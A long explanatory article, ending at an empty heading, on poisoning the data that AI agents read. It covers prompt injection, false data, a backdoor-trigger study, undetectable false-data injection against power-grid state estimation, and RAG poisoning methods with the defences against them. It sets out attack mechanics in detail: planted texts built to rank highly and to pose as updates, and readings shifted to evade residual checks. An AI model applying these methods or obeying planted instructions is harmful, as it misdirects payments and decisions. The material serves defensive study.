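# Data poisoning of AI agent inputs: how altered data steers automated decisions, and how it is detected

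## What an AI agent reads, and what it means to poison it

Input poisoning means altering or planting data that an AI agent reads while it works, in order to change what the agent decides. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can look things up and choose and carry out actions, such as paying a bill, answering an email or placing an order. A language model is the kind of program behind a chatbot, and has learned how to continue text from a great deal of existing text. Someone who poisons an agent's inputs changes a document, database row or web page that the agent is about to read, without changing the model or the agent's software.

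Agents differ from chatbots mainly in how much they do without human review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes them as models combined with tools, data, memory and workflows, which pursue goals over time under limited human oversight and sometimes create further agents for complex work. People still set the goals and permissions. But while someone reading a chatbot's answer has a chance to catch a wrong fact, an agent can make a payment based on one before anyone checks it.

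### From data to decision

Take an invented but ordinary case. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk asks it to settle an invoice for spare parts. The developer has already written standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which tell the model that it handles payments and may approve anything under a certain sum. The agent then gathers what it needs:

- the invoice itself, a document that arrived by email;
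- the supplier's bank account number, from a row in the company's database;
- the payment policy, from the knowledge base, a store of documents from which a search step picks passages for the model to read;
- today's exchange rate, from an outside service (whatever a program sends back when the agent calls it is a tool result);
- the supplier's website, to confirm that the firm exists;
- the agent's own memory, meaning notes it stored in earlier sessions, one of which records that this supplier expects payment within ten days.

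All of it goes into one long text, together with the system prompt and the clerk's request. The model continues that text with a command in a format that the surrounding software recognises, such as a transfer of a given sum to a given account. The software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the same loop in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

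That text comes from many sources. The supplier wrote the invoice, somebody in purchasing maintains the database, and someone outside the company runs the exchange-rate service, but the model receives everything through one channel. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of such systems to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

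In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that both can be fixed the same way. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model can't provide that guarantee because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour its real instructions or mark which passages are data, and both reduce the risk. He doubts that these measures will ever eliminate it, so he would rather put hard limits on what the agent can do.

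### Training-data poisoning, prompt injection and false data

Training-data poisoning alters the data a model learns from, and so changes the model itself. For example, an attacker floods a spam filter with misleading emails so that the filter learns to let the attacker's later messages through. That one happened: NIST records several large-scale efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail for this purpose. It also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and that the company withdrew within a day. (Tay is a less clean case than it looks. The security writers Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, in Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, put its behaviour down to a "repeat after me" command, which would require no learning at all.)

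NIST considers such attacks hard to mount in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. But the attacker may need only a small amount of data. *What Is AI Data Poisoning?*, a guide by the security vendor Check Point, summarises 2025 research by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

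In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the data an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant never accesses the recruiter's system, and reading the CV does not change the model.

False data is a plausible but wrong fact or figure that contains no instruction. For example, an attacker might replace a supplier's account number in a database with their own, so that the payment agent sends them the money. Such tampering is much older than AI. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) mentions altered bank balances, entries removed from criminal records, and murder by deleting an allergy from a medical record. The last two remove data, and an agent is even less likely to notice a missing entry than a wrong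 number.

Training-data poisoning differs from the other two attacks in what the attacker must control. NIST distinguishes control of training data from what it calls resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that a system will take in while running. Prompt injection and false data both need only resource control and are easily confused, but they require different defenses. If a model never obeyed instructions found in its data, the CV trick would fail, but the agent would still pay the wrong account, because it is supposed to take account numbers from a database. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would also miss the false account number, since it contains no command.

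The terminology is unsettled. NIST classifies planting documents in a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection (indirect because the attacker is a third party, not the user), while Check Point classifies it as data poisoning, alongside attacks on training.

Real cases often mix prompt injection with false data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports on 2026 research that distinguishes instructions hidden in web pages from emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content that skews an agent's reasoning. Franklin, one of the researchers, stressed that attackers can chain and layer these. A planted page might give a false price and tell the agent to disregard other sources. One attack can also lead to the other. NIST describes injected text that makes a system summarise its sources wrongly or omit some of them. If a second agent then reads that summary, it gets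 false data but can't see the instruction that produced it.

### Three ways in without a visible breach

The easiest way to poison an agent's input is to publish something in a source the agent already reads. Anyone can put up a web page, post a product review, or send an invoice to a company that accepts them. Operators can't simply cut off these sources. In Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that agents must observe untrusted sources to be useful, and that attackers exploit this same access.

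An attacker can also poison an agent's inputs through legitimate write access. An employee might edit the internal policy page, or a supplier might update its own record through a portal. A customer who chats with an agent that keeps notes can plant a memory that steers later sessions. Permissions generally control who may edit a record, but much less often whether a particular edit is proper. Sinclair College's *Integrity*, a page of security guidance for its staff and students, says safeguards should prevent both changes by unauthorised users and unauthorised changes by authorised users.

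The remaining way is to change data in storage or in transit, by altering the database file directly or by rewriting messages sent to the agent from a source such as a price feed. This usually does require a break-in, but it may happen at a supplier or network provider, where the agent's operator can't see it.

Companies mostly watch for failed logins, malicious software and files leaving the building. A person who publishes a false web page does none of these things. An employee with write access logs in normally and makes one false edit among the hundreds made that day. The agent's own behavior also looks normal, since it queries the usual database and calls the usual payment tool with permissions it really has. Schneier and Raghavan observe that security tools tend to assume hostile code looks different from legitimate instructions, but that an attack through an agent's inputs can't be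 told apart from normal operation "because it is normal operation".

That claim is a little too strong for prompt injection. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their wording, and that failed calls to tools or outside services may reveal the early attempts if the operator logs them. The claim seems about right for a single altered account number, which needs no testing beforehand. Tampering in storage or in transit is more likely to set off ordinary alarms, because the attacker has to get into a machine or a network, but it can still be missed. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, as Schneier and Ottenheimer recount, Russian hackers got into a company's software packaging process, sent malicious code to 18,000 customers, and went unnoticed for 14 months.

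### Integrity, and why Schneier puts it first

*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) calls confidentiality, availability and integrity the pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the data. Availability means that they can get at it when they need it. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorized changes to it, and NIST's glossary entry *data integrity* applies this to data in storage, during processing and in transit. A database can be encrypted and always online and still lack integrity, for example if a thief has replaced an account number in it with their own.

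Schneier has argued in several essays and talks that AI makes integrity the central security problem. He says engineers found workable ways to protect availability, by keeping copies in many places, and confidentiality, by encrypting data, but paid less attention to integrity. AI systems now take in huge amounts of data from sources nobody controls, and they cannot reliably tell good data from hostile data, or data from commands. He therefore classes most attacks on them as integrity attacks, including prompt injection, the manipulation of training data, and small stickers on road signs that fool driving systems. Such attacks are more serious against agents, because agents act. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that Schneier told a security conference that year that correctness becomes paramount once computers have "write access to the world".

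This conclusion depends partly on the definition of integrity. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier uses the word broadly, for data that is correct and accurate from collection to deletion, so even honest mistakes count as integrity failures. That definition covers nearly everything that can be wrong with an input, so it isn't surprising that most attacks on inputs violate it. The conclusion is weaker if integrity means only that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. A false web page meets that standard if its owner published it and it was delivered unaltered. Clive Robinson, a reader, objected beneath the essay that garbage that arrives unchanged has kept its integrity, and that the trouble with what AI reads is mostly whether it is true. He is right on the narrow meaning, and this matters in practice because proving that nobody changed a file does not prove that the file was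 correct to begin with.

The claim about agents holds up fairly well against the objection because it needs only two premises, that agents act on what they read and that fewer people check before the agents act. Neither premise depends on how one defines the word. Integrity failures also affect the other two aims. For example, NIST describes injected text that makes a system leak a user's private data or stops it from using its search function.

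Schneier is less consistent on how much existing tools can do about it. In August 2025 he and Ottenheimer wrote that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, but that a change of mind-set is still needed. Two months later Schneier and Raghavan acknowledged that checksums, signatures and audit logs can be added, but asked, "how do you checksum a thought?" The two positions are compatible if the tools protect data until the model reads it but don't protect how the model then interprets it.

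### Hash, digital signature and provenance

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from an entire file or message. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002), any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different hash. With an approved method, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. A company that kept yesterday's hash of its supplier list can therefore tell whether the list has changed since then, but not who changed it or whether they should have.

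A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a code from the data's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Governments recommended signatures for the data behind AI systems in joint guidance in 2025, but a signature doesn't show that the data is true, so a false invoice signed by a dishonest supplier will still pass the check.

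Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what people and programs have done to it since. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to a web standard for such records, describes it as information people can use to judge the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For the supplier's account number, it would show whether the number came from the signed contract or from an email that arrived last Tuesday.

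## False meter readings in power grids: why a consistency check can miss tampering

The most obvious way to check a doubtful figure is to compare it with others that should agree with it. Power engineers have worked on automatic versions of this check since about 1970, and its weakness is easiest to see in their field because the check is a formula. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that someone who knows a grid's layout and can alter the right meter readings can mislead the control centre without triggering the check's alarm. The attack uses only false data, and the software it misleads contains no language model.

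### How grid software checks its meters

A control centre can't observe a whole grid directly, so software estimates the grid's state from meter readings. The meters measure how much power flows along lines and how much enters or leaves at each bus (a point where lines meet). In the simpler models, the state is the voltage angle at every bus, and differences between these angles determine how much power flows between buses. Staff use the estimated state to decide, for instance, whether to raise one generator's output in case another breaks down.

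The simplified model is linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown states, and e is the meters' random error. H is a table of numbers with one row per meter and one column per state, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. A grid has more meters than states, so the readings overlap. The software picks the estimate x̂ that fits them best by least squares, giving more weight to the more accurate meters:

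x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds the weights. The software then computes Hx̂, the readings the meters should give if x̂ were correct, and compares them with the actual readings, z. The residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The software raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold τ. Even without tampering, meter readings never agree perfectly, so operators set τ according to how many false alarms they will tolerate.

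The test works well for a single broken meter, which disagrees with its neighbours. Engineers had also developed methods for groups of bad readings that mask one another. Liu and colleagues noticed that these methods, which had seemed likely to stop an attacker too, all relied on the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong.

### Why the residual stays the same

Suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers a to the readings, so that the software receives z + a. The estimate becomes x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa. Now let a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. The added term becomes (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c, which is just c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The differences between actual and implied readings are then

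(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate shifts by c, but the residual is unchanged, so the altered readings pass the test if the original ones did. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since it would reject the original readings just as often.

Hc is the change the meters would show if the grid's state really had changed by c, so the altered readings match a possible state of the grid and the check can miss them.

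A small example has two states, x1 and x2, and three equally accurate meters that read x1, x2 and x1 − x2. The true readings are (10, 4, 6), and the alarm threshold is 1. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 15, the readings become inconsistent, because 15 − 4 isn't 6. Least squares then estimates x1 as about 13.3 and x2 as about 5.7. Each reading differs from its estimated value by 5/3, so the residual is 5/√3, or about 2.9. The alarm goes off, although the check can't identify which reading is wrong.

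If the attacker also changes the third reading to 11, the software receives (15, 4, 11). Because 15 − 4 = 11, the residual is zero, but the estimate of x1 is wrong by 5. In the notation above, c is (5, 0) and a is (5, 0, 5).

### How many meters an attack takes

In a fuller journal version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated attacks on five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the largest of which has 1,122 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to alter, and doesn't mind what error results, needs only four in each grid. The size of the grid makes no difference because most buses connect to only a few others, so a change in one state affects only a few readings. An ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find four suitable meters in the largest grid.

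To put a chosen error into a chosen state in that grid, an attacker usually has to tamper with about 10 meters, and at most 27 if the attacker doesn't mind disturbing other states as well. Targeting ten states at once takes 60 to 140 meters. These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to tamper with. When the researchers picked the meters at random, the attacker needed 30 to 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success.

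They also proved that an attack always exists if the attacker can alter more than m − n meters. In the small example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough. With fewer meters, the attacker may find no exact solution but can still shift the estimate somewhat, because the threshold allows for ordinary error.

### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know the current H, which is difficult because maintenance and breakdowns keep changing the grid's configuration, and power companies normally keep this information in guarded control centres. The attacker must also tamper with the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or alter the readings before the software uses them.

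In their 2009 paper, Liu and colleagues warned of "catastrophic impacts" such as large blackouts. By 2011 they had concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit these attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They added that experienced operators may notice something odd before acting on a false estimate. An agent that pays invoices on its own lacks that safeguard. The linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, so an attack designed with it might have little effect on them.

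Later work has weakened some of these reassurances. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that the consistency check can miss the same kind of tampering in the full nonlinear model. The possible error-free readings in that model form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from it. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface doesn't increase that distance.

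The attacker also doesn't need to know H. The general laws of power flow are the same for every grid, and a neural network can learn the rest from past readings, which power companies increasingly process on outside platforms. Xiao and Weng simulated this attack on six test grids of 14 to 200 buses. At the usual setting, unaltered readings should pass the residual test about 95% of the time, and the altered readings passed at least that often. They passed even more often against a detector trained to recognize normal readings. However, the method changes readings all over the grid, so the attacker still has to control a great many meters.

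### Protected meters and independent sensors

Even an attacker who knows H perfectly cannot alter readings from meters the operator has made tamper-proof. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. These are readings from a set of meters that would be enough to determine every state by themselves.

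In the small example, protecting only the third meter doesn't prevent undetected tampering. The attacker can add 5 to both of the other readings to get (15, 9, 6), and the residual is zero because the difference is still 6. If the operator also protects the first meter, the attacker can't change x1 without contradicting the first meter's reading, or x2 without contradicting the third's.

The operator needs at least as many protected readings as there are states, or about 300 of the 1,122 readings in the largest test grid. Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, describe the necessary subset as small, but replacing more than a quarter of a grid's meters takes a lot of work. Finding the best subset in a large grid is also computationally hard, so they developed a fast method that builds a good one step by step. Chen, Lakshminarayana and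 Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, still count high capital costs as the main drawback of protecting meters.

Operators can also add phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, to verify some of the states. This reduces the number of ordinary meters they have to protect, but the sensors and protected meters together must still cover every state. A trusted sensor for x1 alone wouldn't stop an attacker from shifting x2 by changing the readings to (10, 9, 1). The new sensors are also networked computers, and *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) notes that attackers can compromise them, in which case a defence that relies on them fails.

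### Changing the grid to make the attacker's knowledge out of date

Another defence, called moving target defence, is to keep changing H. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust the line's reactance, which affects how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. An operator can change the settings of these devices to make the attacker's copy of H wrong.

Suppose the operator adjusts a line so that the third meter now reads 1.2 × (x1 − x2), while the states stay the same for simplicity. The true readings are (10, 4, 7.2). An attacker using the old H adds (5, 0, 5) and produces (15, 4, 12.2), but the third reading would have to be 13.2 to match the first two. The residual rises from zero to about 0.5, which is too small to trigger an alarm with a threshold of 1. If the operator had doubled the flow instead, the residual would have been about 1.7 and triggered the alarm.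 Doubling the flow still wouldn't catch an attacker who adds 5 to each of the first two readings, since the difference between x1 and x2 stays the same.

Operators therefore have to choose the lines carefully and sometimes make large changes, which can force them to use more expensive generators.

Chen and colleagues looked for a defence that needed smaller changes to the lines. Many researchers have trained neural networks to recognise attacks that pass the residual test, but an attacker can evade these networks too by adding a further small disturbance to the readings. Chen and colleagues replaced the single network with a regularly updated pool of different ones, since a disturbance that works against one network often fails against the others. In simulations, this detected such attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy, and more than 99% when combined with moderate changes to the lines. Xiao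 and Weng's results conflict with this less than they seem to, because the learned detector they defeated only measured how well readings fitted a learned pattern, which is much the same as the residual test.

Changing the lines is less effective if an attacker can predict the changes. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, point out that most existing methods compute a single best plan for each set of operating conditions. The same plans recur when similar conditions return, so an attacker who keeps watching can learn them. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to propose many good plans, so that operators can vary their choice. On simulated grids of 118 and 300 buses, the model's plans scored better than those of earlier methods on a combined measure of detection and cost, and it needed roughly a tenth of the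 computing time. Xiao and Weng think hourly changes may be practical, given how long an attacker needs to learn a new configuration. *ROAM* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to the same defence.

These results are promising, but they come from simulations and depend on the operator knowing more about the grid's current state than the attacker does. Protected meters, by contrast, are proven to work in the linear model even if the attacker knows H completely, as long as the attacker really can't tamper with those meters.

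### A source outside the attacker's reach

The residual test is still worth running because it catches broken meters and careless tampering, and it forces an attacker to alter several readings instead of one. But passing a consistency check is little evidence against tampering if the attacker can alter all the data being compared, because they can make it agree.

The payment agent might compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the supplier portal. If the person who sent the invoice can also edit the portal, the two numbers will match, and checking more copies from the portal won't help. An agent has the same problem when it rechecks a corrupted tool by calling it again, or compares news outlets that all copied one false story. It is much safer to check the number against a signed contract in the company's own archive, or to call the supplier on a phone number the company already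 had, because a thief would have to tamper with those separately.

The outside source also has to cover the fact being checked. A trusted sensor for x1 didn't protect x2, and similarly, a contract that confirms the supplier's account number doesn't show that the invoice amount is right.

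## Planted documents in a company's knowledge base

When an agent looks something up in a company's knowledge base, it reads only a handful of passages, even if there are millions. Someone who wants to change the agent's answer therefore only needs to get a few texts of their own among the passages it reads.

Almost any knowledge base can be worth poisoning. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that consults its company's secure-coding guidance. A false rule in that guidance could put the same security hole into every program the assistant helps to write.

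### How a question finds its passages

Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually works like this:

1. Software cuts every document into short passages of, say, 100 words.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length.
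4. The software scores each passage by how similar its list is to the question's.
5. It pastes the few highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the model's input along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (1, 0) scores only 0.6, so the first one ranks higher. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

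The score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it or how long it has been in the store.

### The two conditions a planted text must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must rank among the top few passages for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it (the generation condition).

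A planted text must rank high in the search results and also lead the model to the false answer, and these requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but would give the model no information. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one that closely resembles the question and one that states the false answer as ordinary fact. In their running example, the text states that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI, and it contains no instructions.

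The attacker can't read the store or send questions to the model, and in the harder version doesn't know which encoder the system uses. The attacker only needs a way to add documents, such as editing a Wikipedia page that the store copies or working for the company.

The researchers tested the attack on three public question sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one passage) and MS-MARCO (Bing searches). The stores held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, respectively. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions per set, and the search step returned five passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 94 to 100%. A bigger store gives little protection because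 the planted texts only have to outrank the passages most similar to the question.

PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which was about as vulnerable, both date from 2023, so these success rates are out of date. The comparisons with simpler attacks are more useful because they show what each condition contributes. On Natural Questions, a text that only repeated the question nearly always reached the model but worked 3% of the time. The false claim without the matching part made up about half of the retrieved texts and worked 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false claim alone worked every time, so an attacker may not need to tailor the text to the search step. Planted instructions worked less often than planted facts on all three datasets.

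The attack also has little effect on unrelated questions. Across 1,000 of them, the system retrieved the planted texts for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. A company that tests its system with general questions would probably not notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded on fewer questions (72%, 58% and 52%), perhaps because the agent writes its own search queries and the attacker has to guess them.

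### One planted document instead of five

Planting five documents for every question is conspicuous, so later attacks use only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better results than earlier attacks with a single document per question. The planted text presents the right answer as outdated and the false one as current. The accurate passages then seem consistent with that claim, because they look like older documents that nobody has corrected yet. Another single-document attack, AuthChain, relies on chains of evidence and authoritative language, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026).

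*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas. Each planted text acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and cites several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. With one text per question, the attack succeeded 86 to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS-MARCO. The tests used four small open models with four to eight billion parameters each.

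The stores were small, though. For Natural Questions, the researchers kept at most 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so almost half of the store was false and a planted passage could easily rank among the top few results. The experiment is better evidence of how readily small models accept a story of changed facts than of how often one planted text would surface among millions.

An agent's readiness to believe notices of change is hard for a company to fix, because many of those notices are genuine. Policy limits change and suppliers switch banks, so an agent that distrusted every notice would keep sending payments to closed accounts.

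### Stores built as graphs

Some systems build a knowledge graph of the people, companies and other things in the documents, and the relationships between them, rather than searching the passages directly. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that this makes existing attacks less effective but also lets a single planted text affect the answers to several questions at once.

*KEPo* (2026) explains that ordinary attacks do poorly because their claims end up in isolated fragments of the graph that rank low in searches. Its own attack avoids this by forging a history that leads from the accepted fact to the false one.

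An attacker who can edit existing documents may need very few changes. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), one attack steered the answers it targeted more than 93% of the time. Another broke up the whole graph built from the documents, without targeting any particular answer. It cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text, or fewer than 500 words in a million.

### How much newer models help

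Newer and larger models resist planted texts better, but unevenly. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted one text per question using Zou and colleagues' method. Llama 3.1, a small open model, gave the false answer 70 to 81% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 24 to 48% of the time. *Architecture Matters* cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude were much more resistant than others.

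*RAGStress* (October 2026) compared five models. All five answered almost perfectly from clean passages, but the quality of their answers varied widely once the passages contained errors. False facts and contradictions hurt their answers far more than numeric typos did.

Much of this resistance probably comes from the model's training data. A model trained on thousands of texts about OpenAI can detect that a passage names the wrong chief executive. Its training data didn't include the travel policy or supplier account numbers of the company using it, so it has no basis for detecting false ones. For the same reason, the finding about typos offers little reassurance about payment agents, since one wrong digit in an account number can be enough to misdirect a payment. Companies also connect models to their documents so that the documents can override what the models learned in training.

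### Filtering out badly written text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Random characters have higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter could discard any passage above some threshold. This works against the gibberish used in some early attacks, but attackers now use language models to write fluent text.

Zou and colleagues found that catching most planted texts by their perplexity also meant flagging a large share of genuine ones. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a threshold higher than the perplexity of 90% of genuine texts. Against the harder version of Zou and colleagues' attack, the filter missed every planted text on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, it missed 46% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 18% of genuine passages. Generated text is often more fluent than genuine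 web text, so the filter may well flag an employee's hurried notes and miss a planted document.

Other simple defences did little better in Zou and colleagues' tests. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because each planted text had different wording. Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rates only to 87%, 93% and 79%. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five reduced the planted texts to about a tenth of the model's input, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

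### Looking for suspiciously similar passages

Five texts that make the same false claim about the same question tend to resemble each other more than honest passages do. TrustRAG, a filter by Zhou and colleagues, therefore sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, using a standard method called k-means, and checks how many words the passages share. If the passages in one group look like near-copies, the filter drops that group. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) also relies on planted passages clustering tightly, but uses a different grouping method because k-means assumes that groups are roughly round.

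Because a single planted text has no near-copies, clustering alone reduced the success rate of a one-text attack only from 73% to 50% on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1. TrustRAG therefore adds a second stage, in which the model generates what information it can about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and discards what conflicts. With both stages, the success rate fell to 9%. With GPT-4o, it was between 4% and 8% across the three question sets. The full filter takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

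These results are good, but the test questions favored the second stage, because GPT-4o could already answer 64 to 80% of them without any documents. If asked which account a supplier uses, the model would have no knowledge of its own to write down, and the filter may do little better than clustering alone.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses three checks. The first groups the passages using a second encoder and keeps the largest group. The second drops any passage whose opening words closely repeat the question. The third uses a model to check whether a passage contradicts what that model learned in training, and by default it runs only when the first two disagree. With five planted texts per question, the checks cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5, another old model, from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%.

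When the researchers reworded the part that resembles the question, as an attacker who knew about the filter might, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Running the third check every time lowered it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long delay for an agent that may search dozens of times in one task. The third check also keeps a contradictory passage if it contains evidence of a genuine update. Lu and colleagues' texts contain fabricated evidence of this kind, so they might well get through, although neither team tested the combination.

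### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits the effect of planted text without trying to identify it. RobustRAG, a system described by Xiang, Wu and colleagues in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so each planted text can corrupt only one of them. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. For free text, it can count keywords across the answers and have the model write a final answer from the common ones.

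If the search returns ten passages, three of them planted, and the other seven all give the right answer, that answer wins by seven votes to three. But if the search returns only five passages and the attacker has planted five that outrank everything else, the false answer wins by five votes to none. Zou and colleagues' main tests were close to the second case, since planted texts made up about 90% or more of the retrieved passages.

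The seven-to-three vote is also optimistic, because many honest passages don't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't. On that estimate, only about two of the seven honest passages would supply the right answer and the other five would supply none, so the three planted texts would outnumber the correct votes.

The method's great advantage is that its protection can be proved. If the right answer leads among the honest passages by more votes than the attacker can add, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the planted texts contain. With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of questions with short free answers. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with as much as 97% against undefended systems answering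 short-answer questions. The share of guaranteed answers falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted.

The paper focuses on one bad passage in ten because it considers web search, where it is hard to push many false pages to the top of the results. An employee who can upload documents to the company's knowledge base doesn't face that obstacle.

Zhou and colleagues tested both defences as the share of planted passages grew. The table gives the attack's success rate on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1. The 20% column corresponds to a single planted passage.

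| Share of passages planted | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Voting weakens steadily as the attacker plants more texts, while clustering is weakest against a single planted text. In the last column, TrustRAG had no genuine passages left to use, so its result there shows how much it relies on the model's own knowledge.

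Answering from each passage separately also works badly when no single passage is enough. To decide whether an invoice needs a manager's approval, an agent might need the spending limit from one document and the supplier's category from another. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested voting on HotpotQA, it cut the attack's success to 1%, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. They used a simplified version of RobustRAG at a strict setting, so this is close to a worst case.

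The increase in running time is hard to estimate. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.16 to 3.65 times the normal time, while Zhou and colleagues, using their own setup, measured 11 to 12 times.

### Why scanning the whole store produces so many false alarms

The filters above check only the passages retrieved for one question. A possible alternative is to scan the entire store once and delete whatever looks planted.

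Suppose a knowledge base holds a million documents, five of them planted. A filter that catches 95% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would be very good by the standards of this field. On average, it would catch 4.75 of the five planted documents, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Reviewers would have to read roughly 2,100 flagged documents for each planted one they found, and deleting everything flagged would remove about 1% of the company's honest documents.

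The same filter does much better on ten retrieved passages if five of them are planted. It still catches 4.75 of the planted passages on average, but the expected number of false alarms is only 0.05. It does better because the attacker wrote the planted texts to match the question, which makes them common among the retrieved passages.

Most questions aren't under attack, however. A system that handles 10,000 questions a day and retrieves ten passages for each would wrongly drop about 1,000 honest passages daily. Losing one is usually harmless because nine others remain for that question, but sometimes only the dropped passage contains the answer.

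*Trustworthy RAG* notes that many defences still clean the documents before the system indexes them. This filtering is more manageable if it covers only new documents. With 1,000 new documents a day, the filter would raise about ten false alarms a day, which one person could review. A log of who added each document would let that person start with those from unfamiliar accounts.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

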